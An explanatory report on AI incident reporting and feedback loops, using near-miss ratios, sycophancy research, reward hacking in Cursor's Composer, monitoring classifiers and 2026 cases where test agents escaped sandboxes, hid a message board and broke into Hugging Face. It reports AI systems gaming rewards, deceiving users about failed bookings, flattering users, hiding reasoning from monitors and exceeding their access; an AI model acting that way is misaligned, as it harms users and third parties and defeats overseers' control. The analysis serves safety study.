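Nobody can check where Heinrich's numbers came from. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes a failed search for the original research. Even Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Manuele also criticized Heinrich for changing the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

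People also quote the ratio loosely. Heinrich's ratio is 300 near misses for each *major* injury. If minor injuries count too, there are 300 near misses for every 30 injuries, or 10 to 1, and the warehouse test takes 100 days. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for intensive care units in India, points out that safety specialists came to call the ratio a "law" although it was only an estimate. No one tested it for more than 30 years, until Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports.

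The figures used in work on AI incident reporting come from hospitals. Wei and Heim cite a study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none, or between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. That estimate goes back to *Incident Reporting*, Wald and Shojania's 2001 review of hospital practice, which gives a range of 3 to 300. Barach and Small had published the same range a year earlier in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, a study of reporting systems outside medicine. Quoting only the top of the range may greatly overstate how much evidence near misses can provide.

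*Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an even higher estimate of about 7,700 near misses for each serious medical accident. The table shows how much the choice of ratio matters to the warehouse developer.

| Near misses per injury | Origin of the ratio | Time to detect a halved near-miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bottom of the range in Barach and Small | 333 days |
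| 10 | Heinrich, counting minor injuries | 100 days |
| 300 | Heinrich, counting only major injuries | Just over 3 days |
| 7,700 | Estimate for serious medical accidents | About 3 hours |

Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. Wald and Shojania, for example, distinguish errors that somebody caught in time from errors that reached the patient but by luck did no harm, and they include both in their range. Researchers also disagree about how bad an injury must be to count. A ratio from an operating theatre is therefore a poor guide to a warehouse, and the developer would do better to measure its own. But measuring it requires enough injuries to count. By Kalra and Paddock's method, estimating an injury rate to within 20% requires about 96 injuries, and this fleet would take 13 years to produce that many.

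### Missing reports

The four-day test also assumes that somebody records every near miss, but hospital staff record far fewer. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, of whom 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the past year. Of those, 69.2% had formally reported none. The survey gives the counts in ranges, such as two to five events, which imply that the nurses reported at most 37% of the near misses they saw.

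If the warehouse recorded a steady 37% of its near misses, the test would take nine days instead of three or four. A change in how much people report is a more serious problem. Wald and Shojania describe a study in which junior doctors reported more harmful events while researchers prompted them every day, and far fewer once the prompting stopped. Patients were presumably no safer afterwards. If a warehouse launches a reporting campaign along with a software update, near misses may appear to rise even as the robots become safer, and they will appear to fall when the campaign ends.

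Near misses are easier to record for robots than for nurses, because a robot's sensors can log every emergency stop without anyone filling in a form. But someone still has to decide which events count as near misses. If only emergency stops count, an update that makes the robot slow down earlier, so that it rarely needs an emergency stop, will lower the count whether or not people are any safer.

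### Whether near misses and injuries have the same causes

*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) separates the idea that minor and severe events occur in a regular ratio from the idea that they have similar causes. The second idea matters more to a developer, because a fix for near misses will prevent injuries only if both have similar causes.

Barach and Small believe that the same patterns of failure come before both near misses and harmful events, and that the difference is whether something or someone intervenes in time. The same software fault may be present whether a worker steps clear of a descending pallet or is hit by it. On this view, near misses are better to study because they are more plentiful, people are less afraid to report them, and they show what prevented the harm.

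Manuele disagrees with how safety managers have applied the triangle. He calls it one of the profession's myths that reducing accidents in general will reduce severe injuries equally. One of his examples is a plant that produced a poisonous gas with no colour or smell. Managers refused to replace a failing detection system and cut maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air. Eventually the detector and the alarm both failed, and a worker died. A campaign against cuts and slips could have improved the plant's accident figures every year without making that death any less likely.

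The same thing could happen in the warehouse. Suppose most near misses happen when workers reach past a robot to pick up dropped items, but 90% of injuries happen during repairs, when the guards are off. An update that makes the robot more cautious around reaching hands could halve the near misses, and the developer would see the improvement within four days. But injuries would fall by only about 5%, and the developer would need years of injury records to learn that they had not halved.

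Both sides can be right, because some near misses are injuries that luck prevented and others could never have hurt anyone badly. The developer could therefore count only near misses that happen the same way serious injuries do, such as an arm moving under power while a person is within its reach. With fewer events to count, the test would take longer, but a fall in the count would be much better evidence that people were safer.

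### What one accident can teach

Although measuring rates requires large numbers, a single event can be enough to find a cause. The pallet accident alone exposed a faulty emergency stop and a dangerous software setting. Barach and Small cite an article on organisational learning aptly titled *Learning from samples of one or fewer*.

Hospitals have learned from incident reports that were too incomplete to show how often harm occurred. Wald and Shojania describe a database run by the main US body that accredits hospitals. It recorded only 1,152 serious events in six years, and a comparison with New York State records suggested that it missed at least 95% of such events. The organisation still used the reports to issue advice on preventing surgery on the wrong part of the body and accidents with infusion pumps. Wald and Shojania found no study showing that incident reporting improved patients'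 outcomes, so it is less clear whether such advice made patients safer. Aviation, which has collected near-miss reports for decades, has a better record.

Heinrich also saw the limits of counting, and complained in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper for insurance statisticians, that accident records listed the machine involved but not the reason for the accident. If a worker removed the guard from a lathe and got hurt, the insurer would record a lathe accident, which didn't help an engineer prevent the next one. Heinrich would have recorded the cause as disregard of instructions. Manuele would also ask why the worker removed the guard, and might find that nobody could meet the production target with it on.

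An investigation of one accident can easily stop too soon. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, quoted by Manuele, warned that investigators often fix the technical fault, replace or retrain the person responsible, and then believe they have solved the problem. Hindsight also makes whatever happened last look like the obvious cause. A single accident cannot show how common its cause is, so a developer may spend months on a rare event and miss a more common danger.

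Once investigators have found a cause, though, they can often test the fix without waiting for anyone to get hurt. An engineer could press a redesigned emergency stop 300 times in an afternoon. If it worked every time, the engineer could use the rule of three to estimate that its failure rate is below 1 in 100 under those conditions. That would be good evidence that the button works, but the next injury may have an unrelated cause.

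## When one failure teaches both safety and capability

The delay in getting evidence about injuries would matter less if developers could learn the same lessons from ordinary failures. If the changes that fixed the warehouse robots' failed picks also prevented injuries, the developer could concentrate on picking, and safety would improve through the same feedback loop as capability, at the same speed.

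### Judging a lesson by its result

A failure teaches a capability lesson if the resulting change makes the system succeed at its tasks more often, and a safety lesson if the change makes harm rarer or milder for the same exposure. These effects determine the kind of lesson, regardless of which data prompted the change, which team made it or how it was labeled in the release notes.

One change can improve both safety and capability. Suppose again that 90% of the warehouse's injuries happen during repairs, and the rest when workers reach past a robot for a dropped item. A better gripper that halves the number of drops will improve picking and prevent a few injuries. A lock that cuts the power during repairs could prevent up to 90% of injuries without improving picking. A stronger motor could let the arm lift boxes it used to drop, but the arm might also hit people harder. If the developer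 looks only at picking data, the gripper and the motor will both seem worthwhile and the lock will seem a waste of money.

Injury counts may take years to show which changes made people safer. Until then, the developer has to work out how people get hurt and whether a change would have prevented it.

### The argument for a single loop

The argument that a single loop improves both safety and capability starts with users, who respond to failures by rejecting bad edits, pressing thumbs-down or cancelling their subscriptions. Developers train on these reactions, so failures become rarer, including the harmful ones. Jackson and colleagues make a version of this argument for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. They say real users are less forgiving than a simulation, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

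That holds if "better" means better for the user, as far as the user can tell. But a user may mistake a harmful result for a success, or the harm may fall on someone else. In the table below, "user" means whoever's reactions reach the developer, which for a warehouse robot is the deployer.

| | The user bears most of the cost | Someone else bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **The user sees a failure** | A robot drops a parcel; an agent deletes a customer's database | A robot strikes a bystander |
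| **The user sees a success** | A chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision | A chatbot writes a convincing message for a fraudster |

The dropped parcel is the example that best fits the argument. The warehouse operator sees the drop, pays for the damage and wants fewer drops, and the developer wants fewer too.

A customer whose database was deleted by an agent will complain, but training on average ratings may teach the agent very little. Such failures are rare, and a thumbs-down counts the same for a lost database as for a minor annoyance. To prevent the next deletion, someone probably has to read the complaint and either block the command or penalize it much more heavily.

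The customer also has to find out about the failure. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users. In one task the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. An agent trained this way might also learn not to mention a deleted database, and the user would think the task had succeeded.

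When a robot strikes a bystander, the deployer can rate the robot's performance but the injured person can't. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The deployer may care a great deal about the injury, out of conscience or fear of a lawsuit, but training on the deployer's satisfaction protects bystanders only as much as that satisfaction depends on their safety.

The argument reverses in the case of the fraudster, who is pleased when the message works. A model trained on that reaction gets better at fraud, so the lesson improves capability but makes people less safe. Developers have to monitor for misuse separately because no fraudster will report it.

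### Cursor's reward gaming

Cursor trains Composer on live use in cycles of about five hours, and the results support both sides. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward without doing better work.

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task and thereby avoid a penalty. Under the simplified rewards from Cursor's Tab model, for example, an edit with a 10% chance of acceptance would have an expected reward of 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, while a discarded example would carry no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

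In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not stepped in. Cursor caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

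Supporters of a single loop can point out that live use exposed these faults. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users still want their work done. The team treats each attempt at reward hacking as a bug report. Critics can reply that training on live use also created the faults.

The critics' point seems stronger to me, because users' reactions alone would probably not have corrected either fault. Users presumably disliked the broken calls, but Cursor's software discarded those examples before training. No single user had much reason to complain about a sensible question, so someone had to watch the edit rate across many users to see the pattern. Nobody was hurt in either case, and both fixes were mainly capability lessons. Cursor could see that Composer was making fewer edits, but a developer may have no similar measure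 for a harm that users never mention.

### Why users reward flattery

Flattery is the best-studied harm that users mistake for good service. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or praises them more than it should. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, in each of which the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

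In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a franker one, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers reported that people rated the sycophantic version 9% higher in quality. Some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who may never get an apology.

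Real ratings provide similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, moderate and severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than average.

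Users gave well below average ratings to conversations where they had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements and, in many cases, said they regretted it. They gave above average ratings where they had adopted false beliefs. Users therefore seem to give low ratings when they recognise harm, as the argument for a single loop requires, but high ratings in some cases when they don't. The ratings cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them, so they cannot show how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

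A developer can do better than train on users' raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts written to invite harmful answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common harmful ones were. This approach avoids the bias in users' ratings but does not correct the harm.

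Even a small minority of users can teach a model to do harm. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of users were likely to reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged the behaviour, while giving everyone else sound advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The users were simulated and the model was small by today's standards, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

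### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models with a mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

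*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI had warnings before release. The company tested several candidate versions on some of its users, who preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. OpenAI said its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

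OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block the release, and the safety tests that could block it dealt mostly with malicious users. Yet sycophancy was against OpenAI's published guidelines, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. OpenAI gave good results from users more weight than its testers' unease and released the model.

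The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. People complained at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

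OpenAI then promised changes to both its training and its release process. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its longer account followed on 2 May, with these commitments:

- to let problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, block a release even when user tests look good;
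- to add tests for sycophancy before release, and improve its other tests and user trials;
- to give more weight to the judgement of expert testers;
- to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI took only five days to go from release to withdrawal, and within a weekend real use had exposed a problem that its tests had missed. But users supplied both the complaints that prompted the withdrawal and the ratings that had helped cause the problem. The complaints helped because people at OpenAI read and interpreted them.

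Restoring the late March version did not remove the problem either, because that version was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. In August the company released GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back more against delusions. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting signs of mental illness. If that finding shows the fix worked, the loop took more than five months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died, though they do not tie all these cases to one version.

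Some users disliked the safer model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after paying customers said they preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026). In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as a model that "some users really love" and that was harming others, according to The Decoder.

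OpenAI could stop training on ratings and still end up with a flattering model. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an online essay, compares a user trial to a step of training. In both cases the developer keeps a change only if it improves the chosen measure. HH did well on one such measure, how many people return. A company that tests enough versions against that measure will tend to select the ones that bring people back, whatever it trained them on.

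### Do safety scores rise with capability?

If safety and capability lessons usually coincided, more capable models should also do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing*, using 26 chat models of the time. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of results that best separates the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match, and −100% means one reverses the other.

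| What a higher safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that graders prefer | 78.7% |
| Discriminates less in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Resists human-written attempts to bypass its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Is less sycophantic | −66.8% |
| Knows less that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

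Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. They warned that developers could use such benchmarks for "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. A capability gain can still improve safety, since a model that repeats fewer myths misleads fewer people, but a developer would have made that improvement anyway in pursuit of capability. By contrast, sycophancy got worse as models improved, and a model that knows more biology is more useful to poisoners as well as biologists.

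A later paper, *PropensityBench* (2025), measures how prone models are to unsafe behaviour when they act as agents. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability (1 would be a perfect correlation), and concludes that making models more capable does not by itself make them safer.

The answer can also depend on how researchers score a single benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' headline scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers counted only how often models correctly recognised harmless records, the correlation was 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have earned a higher headline score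 than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The same audit shows how a weak model can look safe. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score on a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was among the weakest on hard science questions and the worst at recognising harmless behaviour. The benchmark's score ignores whether a model refused, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Making such a model more capable without changing anything else might make it more dangerous.

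Capability may be easier than safety to sum up in one number. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that tests of the same capability tend to rank models in similar orders. Tests of the same safety property (refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content) often do not, and the correlation between two of them is frequently close to zero or negative. This may be because safety consists of many separate things, and the paper does not attribute it to poor test design. A developer that claims its models get safer as they get more capable should therefore specify which harm it means. None of these benchmarks measures how many people are actually hurt.

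## Chatbots and software agents: how failures are found and what developers do next

Developers have to study how a chatbot is really used to find out whether it is hurting people. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can in principle record every message and every command an agent issues. No warehouse has such a complete record of what happens around its robots. But it is hard to find the few harmful exchanges among millions of harmless ones.

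### How developers monitor a service

The first check is an instant filter of the kind described earlier. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and runs while the user waits. For agents, it can also check actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, built for the company's own tests, that looks for agents trying to escape their test environment. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

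A slower classifier then re-examines the exchanges that the filter flags, and people may read the most worrying ones.

Developers also periodically analyse their stored logs. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this can reveal kinds of failure that instant filters miss. For example, a user might split a harmful request into ten innocent-looking questions over a week, and the pattern would appear only when someone looked at them together. How far back developers can look depends partly on how long privacy rules let them keep the logs.

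User complaints can reveal harm that happens after a conversation ends, such as an illness that got worse because someone followed bad advice. Users can report safety problems to Anthropic by email. Anthropic also runs private bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws. Reports also come from researchers, journalists, the police and companies that an agent has affected.

These stages back each other up less than they seem to, because the slower review usually covers only what the instant filter has flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that around 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models with a setting meant only for internal use. The setting stopped the filters from blocking dangerous exchanges and stopped the system from recording which ones they had flagged, so reviewers received nothing.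 Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts.

### Who finds the failures

The 38.3% figure mentioned earlier, the share of failures reported by people rather than automated monitors, comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other companies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of records from the company's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services. The people who reported problems included both customers and Microsoft's own engineers.

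| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor alerts that were false | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to restore service (Microsoft hid the real units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

One reason for the difference is that the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools designed for other kinds of software. Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had reported them. A monitor's alert often includes the name of the faulty service and a link to a repair guide, while a customer may know only that the answers have become strange.

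In this study, an "incident" is a disruption to the service, whether or not it harms anyone. Chen and colleagues also classified a set of the most serious cases by hand. About half involved slow or failing services, another 36% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output, a category that includes faults in the filters meant to block harmful content.

People may well find a larger share of harmful answers than of outages. A monitor can measure how often requests fail and how long they take, but a dangerous answer delivered in half a second counts as a success on both measures. Chen and colleagues note that users often report bad output themselves. However, the data come from a single company and end in early 2024, and monitors may have improved since. The study also excludes failures that nobody noticed.

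Engineers did not always fix the cause when they restored the service. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of them by changing code. They more often used improvised measures or went back to an earlier version, and in about a fifth of cases the service recovered by itself. Restoring service first makes sense when customers are waiting, and engineers can repair the code later. But a developer that stops measuring its loop time when service returns will overestimate how fast it learns.

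### Ninety real alerts among ten thousand

At Microsoft, 11% of monitors' alerts about AI services were false. When a harm is rare, nearly all of a filter's alerts can be false even if the filter is very accurate.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million daily conversations are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
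|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alerts are real, or about 1 in 112. In general, if a share r of conversations is harmful, the filter catches a share c of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the chance that an alert is real is

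rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

With these numbers, the chance that a flagged conversation is harmful is 0.9%. The filter is still very useful, because a team reading 10,090 random conversations a day would find a harmful one only about once every ten days. But if each alert takes two minutes to read, the developer needs 42 people reading eight hours a day.

A second, slower classifier can help. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false alarms, reviewers get about 181 alerts a day, of which 81 are real. One person could read them all in about six hours. But the system now misses 19 harmful conversations a day instead of 10. It may miss more in practice, since a cleverly worded request that nearly got past the first classifier may well get past the second.

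The developer also has to know that the filter catches 90% of harmful conversations. The ten it misses are among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about a million to find one. Developers can test a filter on examples they write themselves, but real users may phrase things differently.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases. The AI agents that the company used to choose transcripts for scanning had overlooked some. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

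Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. At two minutes each, a person would have needed nearly 150 working years to read the flagged transcripts, so a search on this scale is possible only because a model can do the reading. The result therefore depends on how well the model recognises misconduct by other versions of itself.

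People can also dismiss alerts that are real. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was checking its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, for flaws that rewarded cheating. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Reviewers who expect most alerts to be false may dismiss the next one on less evidence.

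### What an investigator needs

An agent's failure can be harder to explain than a chatbot's bad answer, because the agent may have taken hundreds of steps and used several tools along the way. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need in order to find the cause. Suppose an agent that was asked to tidy up old files deletes a company's customer database. An investigator would want to see:

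- the versions of the model, its system prompt and its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools), because the developer may have changed any of them since;
- a log of everything the agent read and did, in order, with its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote down along the way;
- the permissions the agent had, and who had granted them.

These records can help show which of several possible causes led to the failure. If the log shows that the database returned a warning but the scaffolding never passed it on, the developer should fix the scaffolding. If the agent had just read a web page containing hidden instructions to delete data, the cause was a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants commands in text that the agent will read. If the agent saw the warning and reasoned that it didn't matter, the problem is probably in the model or its training. In all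 three cases, the agent had permission to delete a live database, which it did not need for tidying files. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss.

Some of this information is easy to lose. The developer usually has the model's records, while the deployer knows which permissions it granted and why. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems in current agents may not keep enough detail to trace a failure, especially when several agents work together. Public databases rarely contain chains of thought, which companies consider sensitive.

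Developers can also ruin the chain of thought as a safety signal by training on it as they would on capability data. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the reasoning while it went on cheating. Developers therefore try to read chains of thought without training on them. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on them in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the mistake to several wrong settings. Training on failed robot grasps doesn't carry the same risk, because a robot cannot learn to hide an empty gripper from its own sensors.

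### What happens after misuse

Developers find misuse through their filters and logs, or hear about it from people outside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about misuse they have detected. The reports usually describe what the users attempted and how the company responded, most often by closing the accounts and sometimes by changing its filters or models.

Closing an account stops one user until that person opens another, but changing the service can also stop others from repeating the misuse. Chen and colleagues describe a case at Microsoft in which a malicious user got around a limit on how much an image model would process at once. Engineers blocked the user and made the service enforce the limit for everyone. In another case, they fixed a weakness that may not have been exploited yet. Some characters are invisible on screen but readable by a model, so an attacker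 could use them to hide instructions from the user. The engineers changed the code to strip those characters from requests.

Published cases can show that a detection method works, but not how much misuse it misses. If a developer bans twice as many accounts, misuse may have doubled, the filters may have improved, or the service may have twice as many users. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how much people used the service, how many alerts reviewers examined, and how often the same methods reappeared after a ban. Developers have reason to keep some of this private, because a precise account of what their filters catch would help people evade them.

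### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a difficult test of cybersecurity skills, with weaker safeguards than the company's public products have. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents found unapproved ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers.

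| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and the security team opens an investigation |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI rebuilds the affected service |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
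| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and discloses its part |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the activity that began on 8 July, and by then the company its agents had broken into had already announced the intrusion. More troublingly, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the message board that colleagues had noticed in May, or did not understand its importance. They removed exposed credentials and closed a known security hole, and the tests resumed. The team repaired the technical fault without asking why the agents had been looking for one, which is close to what the *Columbia*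 board warned about.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or evaluation. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who must be told about a warning and who can stop a test.

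OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. The agents had kept trying when a task seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is therefore expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely. It is also teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

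There is some evidence that the safeguards work. In a test OpenAI built after the breach, models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The claim about earlier detection is weaker evidence because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The monitor should therefore do well on this breach, but it may do worse on one that unfolds differently.

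OpenAI slowed its capability work in response to the safety lessons. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It published a detailed account and a list of changes 38 days after the 19 July alert, which is fast for an investigation of this size. But the warning in May had led to no comparable response, and the difference was that another company had since been harmed.

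### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and nine days later Anthropic reported the first three of its four break-ins. The lesson reached a competitor this quickly only because OpenAI made it public. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by developers, affected companies and government evaluators.

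On 4 August, outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, from a test in which they had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

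Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common faults, but a reviewer who reads 1% of transcripts has a 99% chance of missing a failure that happens once. By the end of August, Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks escape attempts, moved its riskiest internal tests into better-isolated systems and extended its log reviews to most other internal use of agents.

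In October the company disclosed a milder group of failures, also from testing and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each agency. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026). The police department made the tip public. Agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed.

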